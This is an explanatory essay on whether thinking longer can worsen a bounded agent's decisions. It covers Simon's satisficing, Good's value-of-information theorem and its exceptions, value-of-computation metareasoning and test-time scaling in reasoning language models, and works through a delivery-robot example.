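# Whether thinking longer can make a bounded agent decide worse

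## What it means for a bounded agent to think too long

A bounded agent is a decision maker with limited time, memory and computing power. Every person is one, and so is every computer program that runs on a finite machine and must act before a deadline. Such an agent must decide how long to think as well as what to do. People call it "overthinking" when they suspect that a person or machine would have done better to stop sooner, although most advice favours thinking more. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied the question, and they disagree partly because the word covers several different failures.

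The limits vary from agent to agent. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, names three that bind human beings: a short life to learn in, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no means of copying the contents of one brain into another. Engineers can relax all three for a machine by adding processors or by copying what one system has learned into the next. They cannot remove every limit, because the number of possibilities grows faster than the capacity of any hardware. The philosopher John Pollock calculated that someone who makes 300 decisions in a week, each between two options, has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible plans for that week, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe (*Resource Bounded Agents*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

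Deliberation here means computation that an agent does before acting, without gathering new observations. A doctor who thinks again about a set of test results is deliberating, but one who orders another test is gathering a new observation. The two are easy to confuse because both take time and can change the doctor's mind.

An agent with unlimited computing power would have no reason to deliberate, because it would already know everything that followed from its information. The standard theory of rational choice assumes agents like this. The statistician Leonard Savage described a problem with that assumption in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces. If a person has to bet on a remote digit of π, the theory requires them to compute it, since the digit follows from the definition of π, even if the computation costs more than the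 prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

### Simon's starting point: search until something is good enough

The American social scientist Herbert Simon had by then proposed a different starting point. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists what the classical theory requires of a chooser: a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those values, and either certainty about what each action will lead to or a probability for each result. He found no evidence that people perform, or could perform, these computations when making complex choices. In a 1956 sequel, he asked how simple a creature's methods of choice could be if its surroundings were favourable.

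Simon's replacement has two parts, search and a stopping rule. The agent sets an aspiration level, a standard that an option must meet to count as satisfactory. It examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets the standard. Simon called this satisficing. For example, a man selling his house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches that price. The standard rises when good options prove easy to find and falls when they prove scarce.

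Simon also tried the idea on chess. A player looks for positions that are clearly won, picks a move that seems to lead to one, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if some reply spoils it. In the middle of a game, eight moves by each side allow roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. In each of two positions that Simon worked through himself, the procedure left him fewer than 100 lines to examine. This is one person's rough estimate, but the reduction is large enough to be convincing.

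A person selling a house can compute the best moment to stop searching if he knows the probabilities of all future offers. Simon showed in an appendix that the lowest price the seller should accept on any day equals the amount he can expect to get by refusing that day and choosing well on every later day. The calculation runs backwards from the last day. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000 or $18,000, and the seller must sell on the third day. He can expect $15,000 on average that day, so on the second day he should refuse anything lower. If he reaches the second day, he therefore has an even chance of getting $18,000 then, and otherwise expects $15,000 on the third. This averages $16,500, which is the lowest price he should accept on the first day. Real sellers seldom know the probabilities. Simon's ordinary seller instead starts with a high price, watches what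 offers come in, and adjusts.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) gave the general reason for preferring satisficing to an optimal search. To optimise the search, an agent would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching further, in a situation already too complex for it to work out. Critics reply that the agent faces the same difficulty when it sets its standard for a good enough option. A car buyer whose standard is too low, for example, will take the first car on the lot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that finding the right standard may be as hard as optimising.

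Simon's examples mix observation with deliberation. The house seller waits for news from outside, while the chess player works only on the position in front of him. Simon's agents stop because they have found an option that is good enough. He observed that a chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without worrying about whether another move also forces mate. His theory doesn't imply that looking further would have led the player to a worse move, so that stronger claim needs a separate argument.

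### Four complaints that "overthinking" runs together

In the mildest case of thinking too long, the extra thought is wasted because it doesn't change the choice. For example, a diner decides on the soup, considers the other dishes for five more minutes, and then orders the soup.

Extra deliberation is a net loss when it improves the choice, but the improvement is worth less than the time or resources used. A traveller takes a net loss if she spends twenty minutes studying a bus timetable to find a connection that saves her five. So does Savage's bettor if he computes his digit of π and wins a prize smaller than the cost of the computation. Delay can do harm even when thinking uses few resources, because circumstances change in the meantime. artint.info's *Agent Design Space*, a textbook chapter on the design of artificial agents, describes an agent that takes ten minutes to work out what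 would have been best ten minutes ago.

In a worsened choice, extra deliberation leads the agent to a worse option, even if the time it takes is ignored. For example, an exam candidate with time to spare rechecks a correct answer, talks himself into a different one and crosses out the first. This differs from a net loss, which would disappear if the clock stopped while the agent thought. The traveller would then have gained from her twenty minutes, but the candidate would still have lost a mark. Machines could make worsened choices too. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian consider a chess program that makes the best possible use of a fixed time for each move. They expect it to choose the same move as a perfectly rational player in most cases, but they call the agreement in a sense accidental, because the program might abandon that move with further deliberation.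 They say this in a footnote and don't measure how often it happens.

Paralysis is deliberating until it is too late for action to be useful, as when someone weighs two job offers until both have lapsed. The reasoning may be faultless. Russell and Subramanian describe programs that eventually return the choice that would have been right when they began. A chess program of this kind picks the correct move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

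The complaints call for different remedies. Faster processing would help the traveller and the slow chess program, but the examination candidate would still reach his wrong answer, only sooner. Evidence for one complaint is therefore weak evidence for another. For example, showing that people dither over menus doesn't show whether dithering makes them order badly.

### A delivery robot, and how to judge its choice

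Later sections use the following example. A delivery robot can take route A, which is worth 5 for certain, or route B, which crosses a bridge and is worth 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed. The robot estimates a 40% chance that the bridge is open, so route B's expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the robot takes A.

Before setting off, the agent could, with some work, use the bridge's timetable in its memory to figure out whether the bridge is likely to be open when it arrives. This would be deliberation, because the agent already has the timetable, whereas driving to the river to look would be observation.

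Suppose the robot takes A without thinking and the bridge turns out to be open. It gets 5 when it could have had 10, but A was still the better choice given what it knew. Likewise, a robot that chose B and got across would have chosen badly and been lucky. Because a single result depends on both the quality of the decision and chance, decision quality has to mean the expected result of the chosen option, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

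Russell and Subramanian note that the classical definition bases the expectation on the agent's own beliefs, which is why perfect rationality does not require omniscience. This standard is awkward for judging overthinking because deliberation changes the beliefs. An agent that always does what currently seems best to it will never judge that thinking has led it to a worse option. Suppose the robot consults its timetable, reads the wrong column, and becomes 70% confident that the bridge is open. By its own beliefs, B is now worth 7, and thinking has raised the value of its choice from 5 to 7. But if the column has no connection with the bridge, and the bridge is in fact open on four such occasions in ten, B still yields 4 on average and the robot has made its choice worse by 1.

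The standard for judging decisions must therefore stay fixed while the agent's opinions change. In the example, the bridge is open on 40% of the occasions that look like this one to the robot before it thinks, and thinking helps if it improves the robot's long-run results on those occasions. In a related shift, Russell and Subramanian propose evaluating an agent's whole program across the situations it will meet, whereas earlier theorists evaluated single acts or single episodes of thought. Experimenters do much the same when they give people or machines many problems with known answers and compare the averages.

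### Machines that think before they answer

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. It can therefore do little computation on a hard question if it has to answer at once. Writing intermediate steps first lets it do more, because it can use each step in working out the next.

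A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers commonly train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and reinforce whatever reasoning ends in a correct answer. The text the model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace. Researchers measure the length of a trace in tokens, which can range from a few dozen to many thousands.

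Test-time scaling means improving a trained model's results by letting it compute more on each problem. One method is to let the trace grow longer; another is to have the model attempt the same problem several times and take the most common answer. Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, often with levels such as low, medium and high, which the user can use to tell the model how much to reason. The setting does not usually fix a number of tokens, so at the same level a model may write a short trace for an easy question and a long one for a hard one.

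These systems are convenient to study because an experimenter can give the same model the same question at several lengths of reasoning, which is hard to do with a person who remembers the first attempt. A trace counts as deliberation here as long as the model works from the question and what it learned in training. Once it searches the web or opens a new file, it is also gathering observations, and a better result may come more from what it found than from how long it thought.

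### Four positions

One position is that extra thought cannot hurt an agent that uses it properly. It draws on Good's theorem, the statistician I. J. Good's proof that, under stated assumptions, free information never lowers expected utility. A second position is that thought hurts only through its cost, so an agent should continue only while the value of computation, the expected improvement in its decision minus the cost of computing further, is positive. A third position, contrary to both, is that even free thought can worsen a choice, because a limited reasoner makes mistakes and may act on them. A fourth is that reasoning about oneself or one's rivals can backfire because it changes the situation being reasoned about. The factual disagreements are over whether real reasoners' errors shrink or grow as they think longer, how soon the gains fall below the costs, how often an agent's reasoning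 changes what it or others will do, and whether an agent can detect any of this in time to stop.

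## The view that extra thought cannot hurt

In 1967, I. J. Good published a proof that a rational agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it acts. The view that extra thought cannot hurt extends this result from observing to thinking. The proof is valid, but the extension needs further assumptions that a bounded agent may not satisfy.

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Suppose a bettor could work out a horse's chance of winning either from a single fact, that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything they know about the race. Under the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, so there is no reason to prefer the second figure when betting. Good answered that using more evidence leads to better bets on average. Torsell (2024), in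 *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent has to choose an act *a*, and the value of each act, u(a, s), depends on which state *s* the world is in. If the agent chooses at once, it takes the act with the highest expected value, which is worth

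max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) u(a, s).

Suppose instead that it first makes an observation with several possible results *e*, and then takes the best act given the result. Before observing, it can expect to get

Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | e) u(a, s).

Good's theorem is that the second quantity is at least as large as the first. For the proof, let f(a, e) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s and e) u(a, s), where P(s and e) = P(e) P(s | e). This is the part of act *a*'s expected value that comes from occasions when the result is *e*. The first quantity is then max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> f(a, e), and the second is Σ<sub>e</sub> max<sub>a</sub> f(a, e). The second can't be smaller, because it uses the best act for each result, and that act contributes at least as much as the one act the first uses for every result. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the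 result.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income after tax could choose one tax regime for the whole United States, or choose the best regime for each state separately. Choosing separately must do at least as well, because the government could still choose the same regime for every state.

The delivery robot illustrates the theorem. It can take route A for a guaranteed 5, or route B for 10 if the bridge is open, which it is 40% of the time. Suppose the robot can run a free computation on its stored timetable that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed. Out of 100 trips, the computation will return "open" on 32 of the 40 when the bridge is open and on 12 of the 60 when it is closed, for a total of 44. The table gives f(a, e) for each route and result.

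| | Result "open" (44%) | Result "closed" (56%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Always take B | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Take the better route for each result | 3.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

Thinking therefore raises the expected value from 5 to 6. A computation that was always right would raise it to 7, because the robot would get 10 on 40% of trips and 5 on the rest. If the computation were right only 60% of the time, the bridge would have an even chance of being open after the result "open", so B would be worth 5, the same as A. The robot would then gain nothing by thinking, which the theorem allows.

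The theorem also allows thinking to lead to a worse result on a particular occasion. On 12 trips in 100, the computation wrongly returns "open", and the robot gets 0 when it would have got 5 without thinking. On 32 trips, it gets 10 instead of 5. Thinking improves the robot's decisions because the gains outweigh the losses, but a person who saw only one of the bad trips might wrongly conclude that the robot had overthought.

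### From evidence to thought

Good's theorem is about making observations, whereas the robot is deliberating. Good partly connected the two. To show that people should use all the evidence they already have, he suggested treating that evidence as a record and a look at the record as an observation, so that his proof applies to consulting the record. This covers a robot that looks up a stored fact, but not obviously one that has to work out what its stored facts imply.

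A logically perfect agent would already know the result of the computation, so doing it would not change its choice. Savage's bettor does not know the digit of π, and it seems sensible for him to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 10%. But as Wheeler notes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Savage's postulates imply that people should act on the logical implications of all they know. The bettor violates these postulates by being unsure, and Good's proof assumes an agent that satisfies them. So the theorem, as it stands, proves only that thinking cannot hurt a logically perfect agent, which is trivially true.

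In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a looser standard, under which a statement counts as possible for a person unless the person knows it to be false. Someone who knows the definition of π but not its thousandth digit can then reasonably spread their probabilities over the ten possible digits until they have done the calculation. Finding out the digit becomes like finding out tomorrow's weather, and one can ask what the answer would be worth.

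Hacking's approach has a drawback, because the ordinary axioms only constrain how a person's probabilities fit together at one time. In a passage that Neth quotes in *Rational Aversion to Information*, Hacking points out that P(s | e) is formally just the ratio of two probabilities. The axioms don't guarantee that a person who learns *e* will believe *s* to that degree. We can assume that a perfect agent will, but whether a real person revises their beliefs this way after a long calculation is a question of fact.

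Good later developed the idea of probabilities that change through thinking alone, which he called evolving or dynamic probabilities. Chess was one of his examples. A player who analyses a position may become more confident that White is winning, although the pieces haven't moved.

A more recent approach treats thinking as sampling. Icard's Stanford dissertation, *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014), bases its account of inference on random sampling and analyses metareasoning in terms of the value of information. An agent that samples generates possible cases from what it knows and judges how likely something is by how often it turns up, rather than storing a complete list of probabilities. The agent doesn't know what a sample will be before drawing it, so it can treat each one much like an observation.

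Suppose the robot runs its 80% computation three times, the errors are independent, and it goes with the majority answer. The majority is right about 90% of the time, which raises the robot's expected value from 6.0 to about 6.5. But if the robot makes the same mistake on every run, the second and third runs add nothing. Rerunning the computation helps only to the extent that the new errors differ from the earlier ones.

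### Keeping the first answer

A simpler argument needs almost no mathematics. Savage pointed out that an agent who learns something before choosing can still do anything it could have done without learning it, because "the person is free to ignore the observation." Similarly, an agent that remembers its first answer can think for any length of time and then give that answer. If thinking uses no resources and the delay does no harm, the agent seems to have nothing to lose by thinking longer.

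The robot has four plans once it can run its computation. It can always take A, which is worth 5, or always take B, which is worth 4. It can also take B after "open" and A after "closed", which is worth 6, or do the reverse, which is worth 3. The first two plans were available without the computation, so the best of the four must be worth at least 5.

Ahmed and Salow defend a principle along these lines, called Conditionality. It recommends making one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. The agent need not learn the answer. For example, a bettor could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of a certain metal and another if it is not. Because "depending" on the answer includes doing the same thing either way, the principle amounts only to the claim that a set of options is at least as good as any smaller set it contains. They regard this as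 the platitude that makes Good's theorem seem obvious.

This is a good argument about what the agent could do, but it doesn't show what the agent will do. The larger menu also contains a plan worth only 3.0, less than either of the original two. The exam candidate who crossed out a correct answer still remembered it and could have kept it, but he had come to believe it was wrong. Always keeping his first answer would have protected him, but it would also have made rechecking useless. To benefit from more thought without any risk, he would need to know when his second answer was better than his first.

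### How the assumptions can fail

Good's theorem requires that the observation take no money or time and lose the agent no opportunities. Both sides agree that such losses can make further thought unwise. Neth's example is a driver who shouldn't think for long before braking at a red light. The more interesting failures happen even when thinking involves no such loss.

Good assumes that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly, moving from P(s) to P(s | e) when it learns *e*. Neth argues that a rational person should not be certain of this. Psychologists have documented many ways in which people misjudge evidence, and a person who knows this has reason to suspect that they might misjudge it too.

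In one of Neth's examples, a fair coin will be tossed twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she does best not to bet. She can see the first toss for free before deciding. If she reasons correctly, this makes no difference. But she thinks there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then make a bet with an expected loss of 50 cents. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so Ann does better not to look.

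In that example the information is useless even to a perfect reasoner. Neth therefore adds a second, in which the coin may be biased and Ann doesn't know which way. If the first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the second is two in three. A modest bet on heads, which wins or loses $1, then has an expected value of 1/3. But Ann fears that she will overreact and choose a larger bet, which wins $2 or loses $10 and has an expected value of −2. Looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse to look if the chance of overreacting is greater than one in seven. (Neth has her become 90% confident when she overreacts. At exactly 90% the two bets look equally good to her, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.)

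The same calculation applies to thinking. Suppose the robot has some chance of confusing the two results and taking the wrong route for each. The confused plan is worth 3.0 and the correct one 6.0, so computing first is better than taking A straight away only if the chance of confusion is below one in three. The robot can tolerate a higher chance of error than Ann, who should refuse to look once her chance of overreacting passes one in seven. The tolerable chance depends on how much the mistakes lose compared with how much correct reasoning gains.

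Good also assumes that an observation tells the agent exactly which of several non-overlapping possibilities is true. Without this assumption, evidence can mislead in a predictable way. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points to 53, they can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so "even" looks more likely although the true answer is odd. When the hand points to an even number, "odd" looks more likely. Suppose a bet on either costs 60 cents and pays $1. Someone who doesn't look will rightly refuse both bets, while someone who looks will always buy the losing one.

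Ahmed and Salow argue that even a person who knew all this couldn't use it to work out where the hand was, because they can't tell exactly what evidence they have received. This is controversial. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das notes that one can dismiss the case by rejecting its assumptions about margins of error, and he offers other cases that don't need those assumptions.

In the simplest case, an agent is 99% confident that a wall is red but thinks it might be white and lit by a red lamp. It can take a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and 0 otherwise, or a safe option that always pays 0.995. Before looking, it should take the safe option, because the bet is worth only 0.99. The wall will look red whether it is red or white, and if the agent then treats its redness as certain, it will switch to the bet. Here the agent may receive false evidence, and Das admits that a loss is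 then hardly surprising. So he constructs a more complicated case in which the agent learns only truths from sight and smell, but its confidence still rises whatever it finds. He proves that if an agent expects an inquiry to raise its confidence in some claim no matter what, there is some decision that the inquiry would make worse.

Das writes about perception, but his result also applies to thought. An agent who mistakes a miscalculation for a proof is like someone looking at the wall under the red lamp. Some people always become more convinced of a hunch when they go over it again. If they can predict this, further thinking isn't a fair test of the hunch, and there are some bets they should make before they start.

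Some people have preferences that no expected-utility maximiser could have. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random. Most people prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on 2 to 11 (a 10% chance) to one that pays $1 million on 1 to 11 (an 11% chance). But most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble that pays $5 million on 2 to 11, $1 million on 12 to 100, and nothing on 1. This pattern is called the Allais paradox, after the French economist Maurice Allais.

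Ahmed and Salow suppose that the person can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each pair pay the same. If it is not, both pairs become the same choice, between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The person can't then prefer the gamble in one pair and the certain million in the other. So in at least one pair, finding out will leave them willing to take the option they now reject, with no benefit to make up for this.

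The proof uses the same P(s) for every act, which would be wrong if acts influenced the states, for example if sending the robot along route B made the bridge more likely to close. Das notes that both main schools of decision theory allow exceptions of this kind, one when an act is merely evidence about the state and the other when it is a cause. The best-known cases are games, where a player can end up worse off by being better informed if an opponent knows about it.

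Good assumes that the agent has a single number for each probability. Wheeler considers someone who can say only that Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is between 10% and 90%. A friend tosses a fair coin and offers this person a bet that pays €1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany fails to win and the coin lands tails. Otherwise the person loses €1. Before the person sees the coin, the chance of winning the bet is exactly 50%, whatever Germany's chances are. The bet's expected value is therefore 0, so the person will prefer it to paying 50 cents to get out.

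Now suppose the person sees that the coin has landed heads. The bet then depends on whether Germany wins, which has a probability somewhere between 10% and 90%. The range would be the same if the coin had landed tails. A cautious person who judges options by their worst expected value will now value the bet at −€0.80 and pay the 50 cents. They know beforehand that they will do this however the coin lands, so they would prefer not to see it. The example comes from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, and statisticians call the widening of the range dilation.

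### Is the exception an error?

Defenders of the theorem reply that in each of these cases either the information was not really free or the agent has made a mistake. The gambler's fallacy is plainly a mistake, and they say much the same about Allais preferences, because a person who has them would pay $1 to avoid free information and end up with a gamble they could have had for nothing. They can also say that the cautious bettor uses a poor decision rule.

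Some go further and use the theorem to test theories of rationality. Neth quotes Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld, who know of only one theory that never requires or permits an agent to pay to avoid free data: expected-utility theory with a single precise set of starting probabilities (and a technical condition on how these add up). If refusing free information is always irrational, this counts heavily in the theory's favour. Neth replies that Ann follows that theory exactly and still refuses to look. A reasonable fear of making a mistake is enough for her to refuse, even if she has made none.

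The defenders are right about many of the individual cases, but their reply removes most of the claim's interest for a bounded agent. If every harmful thought counts as an error, the claim is only that thinking never hurts an agent that thinks without error. An engineer deciding whether to let a machine reason for longer needs to know how often it will make errors and how much harm they will do. We have to measure both, because neither follows from the theorem.

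### What longer reasoning has gained in practice

Some measurements from language models strongly favour more thought. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 worked problems and then controlled how long it reasoned. When the model was about to stop, they suppressed its end-of-reasoning marker and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 50% to 57%. The set has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers, and its exact size doesn't deserve much weight. But the comparison isolates the effect of deliberation, because the model and questions stayed the same and the model gathered no new observations.

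Repeated attempts produced a larger gain. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero solved 71.0% of the same contest's problems on an average attempt, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts. This method is similar to that of the robot that runs its computation several times and goes with the majority.

Voting helps on a question when the model's most common answer is the right one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right on 60% of attempts. The majority of three independent attempts will be right about 65% of the time. If the model is right on only 40% of attempts, the majority of three will be right about 35% of the time, so the extra computation makes its answer worse. DeepSeek's gain shows that voting helped more than it hurt on this contest. An agent that could tell the two kinds of question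 apart would do better still, by voting only where it helps and keeping a single answer elsewhere.

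## The view that thought hurts only through its cost

For most agents, thinking takes time or energy, or means missing chances. The second view holds that extra thought does harm only through these losses, so an agent should weigh the likely benefit of each computation against them.

This comparison is part of metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. Good's theorem ignores the cost of thinking, but he also described a kind of rationality that includes it. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) reports that he called this Type II rationality and later applied the idea to chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) sets out their general theory of how a program should control its own computations. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have since used the theory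 to explain human thinking, under the name resource-rational analysis.

### The value of a computation

Suppose an agent's present beliefs are *b*. If it stops thinking now, it will take the act that looks best, and U(b) is the value it expects from that act. A computation *c* would change its beliefs to *b′*, but it can't know beforehand what *b′* will be. If the agent is going to act straight after the computation, the value of computation is

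VOC(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c),

where E[U(b′)] is the average of U(b′) over the possible results. Often the agent will be able to compute further before it acts. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give the general definition, which they credit to Russell and Wefald. It is the improvement the agent can expect if it performs *c* and then continues in the best way, minus the expected cost of the whole series. The agent should perform whichever computation has the highest value, and stop when none has a positive value.

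Suppose Savage's bettor wins $10 for correctly naming a remote digit of π. A guess is worth $1 on average and knowing the digit is worth $10, so on this view he should compute it only if the work costs him less than $9. If he got $10 whatever he answered, the computation would be worth nothing, because it couldn't improve his result.

The harm from thinking longer often comes from delay. Horvitz and colleagues describe a program that advises doctors in intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once, or she may have a cardiac arrest. If her trouble is mild, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. The program can keep refining its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, but she may be getting worse in the meantime.

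Let *p* be that probability. The doctors should use the ventilator if *p* times the benefit to a patient in failure exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm to a patient who doesn't need it. If the benefit is four times the harm, they should use it whenever *p* is above 20%. If waiting has halved the benefit, the threshold rises to 33%, so some estimates that would have justified treatment earlier no longer do. A program that already puts *p* at 90%, and expects it to stay far above the threshold after further thinking, should recommend the ventilator immediately.

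### The robot pays for its thinking

Suppose each run of the delivery robot's 80%-reliable computation now reduces its payoff by 0.6, and the errors are independent. Route A still yields a certain 5, and route B still has a 40% chance of yielding 10. The table shows the robot's expected payoff if it decides beforehand how many runs to make.

| Number of runs | Expected value of the chosen route | Cost of thinking | Net value |
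|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 0.6 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 6.16 | 1.2 | 4.96 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 1.8 | 4.68 |

The second run adds little because it changes the choice only if it contradicts a first result of "open". One "open" and one "closed" cancel out, so the robot is back at 40% and takes A. It therefore takes B only if both runs return "open", which happens on 28 trips in 100. The bridge is open on 25.6 of those, which contributes 2.56 to the average. The robot gets 5 on each of the other 72 trips, which contributes 3.60, so the average is 6.16.

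Two runs improve the robot's choice by 1.16 but cost 1.2, so it ends up slightly worse off than if it had not thought. This is a net loss in the sense defined earlier, and a lower cost per run would remove it. Whether three runs count as overthinking also depends on that cost. At 0.1 per run, the net values for one, two and three runs would be 5.90, 5.96 and 6.18, so three runs would be the best of these plans.

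The values in the second column never fall because of how the example is built. The robot knows how reliable its computation is and draws the right conclusion from every result, as Good's theorem requires. Callaway and colleagues also state as a condition that expected decision quality improves steadily with the number of computations. These models therefore assume that thought hurts only through its cost, and experiments have to test whether this holds for real reasoners.

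### Thinking as a series of decisions

The robot could instead decide after the first run whether to make a second, taking A if the result is "closed" and running the computation again only if it is "open". This plan leads to the same choices as two fixed runs, because after a first "closed" the robot would take A whatever the second run showed. But the robot makes only 1.44 runs on average, so its net value is about 5.30 instead of 4.96. A single run is still better, at 5.40.

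Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat deliberation as a sequential decision problem, the same kind of mathematical problem as planning a series of moves in a game. The agent's position is the list of results it has obtained so far. From each position, it can perform another computation, at a cost of *c*, or stop and take the act that now looks best. If it makes *N* computations in all, the value of its plan is the expectation of

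(value of the best-looking act when it stops) − cN.

In simple cases, a computer can find the best plan by working backwards from the last possible decision, much as Simon did for the house seller. When *c* is 0.6, the robot's best plan is to run the computation once and then act on the result.

Hay and colleagues prove a limit on how much an ideal agent will think, because no amount of computation can be worth more than learning the truth. Learning whether the bridge is open would raise the robot's expected value by 2, from 5 to 7, so a plan with an expected cost above 2 would be worse than acting at once. Each run costs 0.6, so the best plan can't average more than 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3, runs.

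Working out the value of every possible series of computations is laborious, so a common shortcut is to look only one step ahead. The agent assumes the next computation will be its last, and stops if that computation isn't worth its cost. This is safe when each computation adds less value than the one before, but fails when several computations are valuable only together.

Suppose each run costs the robot only 0.1 and the first has returned "closed". The chance that the bridge is open is now one in seven. Even if the next run returns "open", the chance will rise only to 40% and the robot will still take A. A robot that looks one step ahead therefore sees no benefit in another run and stops. But two more "open" results would raise the chance to 73% and make B worth about 7.3. Making a second run, and a third only if the second returns "open", would raise the expected value of the robot's choice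 by about 0.29 for an expected cost of about 0.13, so the robot should continue.

Callaway and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit would be very harmful. One simulation might not make her confident enough to leave people where they are, but two or more might. If she judges the value of each simulation separately, she may run none and evacuate a city needlessly.

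Hay and colleagues prove that an agent that looks only one computation ahead can think too little but never too much, as long as it has the right probabilities and costs. Whenever this method recommends another computation, the best plan does too. In their simulated choices among 25 options, the method's results stopped improving even as the cost of computation fell, because it quickly reached a point where no single computation could change the choice.

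They tested their method in the board game Go by modifying a program that chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations of the game. The new version estimated how useful another simulation would be, stopped when the estimate fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With a nominal 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64% of its games against the original. The new version also used a different rule for choosing which moves to simulate, so stopping early may not account for all of the gain.

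### When deliberation does not end

An agent that follows this theory may have no fixed limit on how many computations it performs, although Hay and colleagues prove that the best plan eventually stops with probability 1. In their example, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal chances. It can simulate the uncertain option any number of times, at a small cost each time. For some costs, it should continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse, and there is no limit on how many simulations that can take.

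From a tie, the chance that the next two simulations produce another tie is 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give it as one-third, but their own probabilities lead to 4/9.) The chance that the agent is still undecided after 20 simulations is therefore about 3 in 10,000. By then, it could have spent more on simulations than the whole decision was worth. But it can't recover what it has already spent, and its prospects at each tie are the same as at the start, so it is right to continue each time. An observer who looked only at the total spent might wrongly conclude that the agent had overthought the decision.

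The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two options are, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters correspondingly less. An agent might therefore spend the most time on its least important decisions.

The value of computation resolves part of this puzzle, because options that look equal may still differ greatly in value. If the robot thought the bridge had an even chance of being open, both routes would be worth 5 to it, and one run of its computation would improve its choice by 1.5, compared with 1 when it starts from 40%. A near tie is then a good reason to think, because B will turn out to be worth either 0 or 10 and a little evidence can settle the choice. But if the robot knows that each of two routes is worth between 4.9 and 5.1, even perfect knowledge could gain it no more than 0.2. Since a run of the computation takes away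 0.6, it should pick either route at once. Fredkin's warning applies to this second kind of tie, but agents can avoid the problem if they can tell with little computation how little is at stake.

Recognising what is unimportant may take a long time. In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The first model pulls out the wagon that holds the battery without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second model that works out the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts to prove how many times the wheels will turn. The designers teach a third model to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing the thousands of facts it has decided to ignore, until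 the bomb goes off.

No item on the third robot's list helps it decide what to do, but the robot has to consider each one to find that out. It needs a way to leave most facts unexamined. Dennett's story is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often real machines fail like this, but it illustrates why checking every thought for relevance may lengthen the delay.

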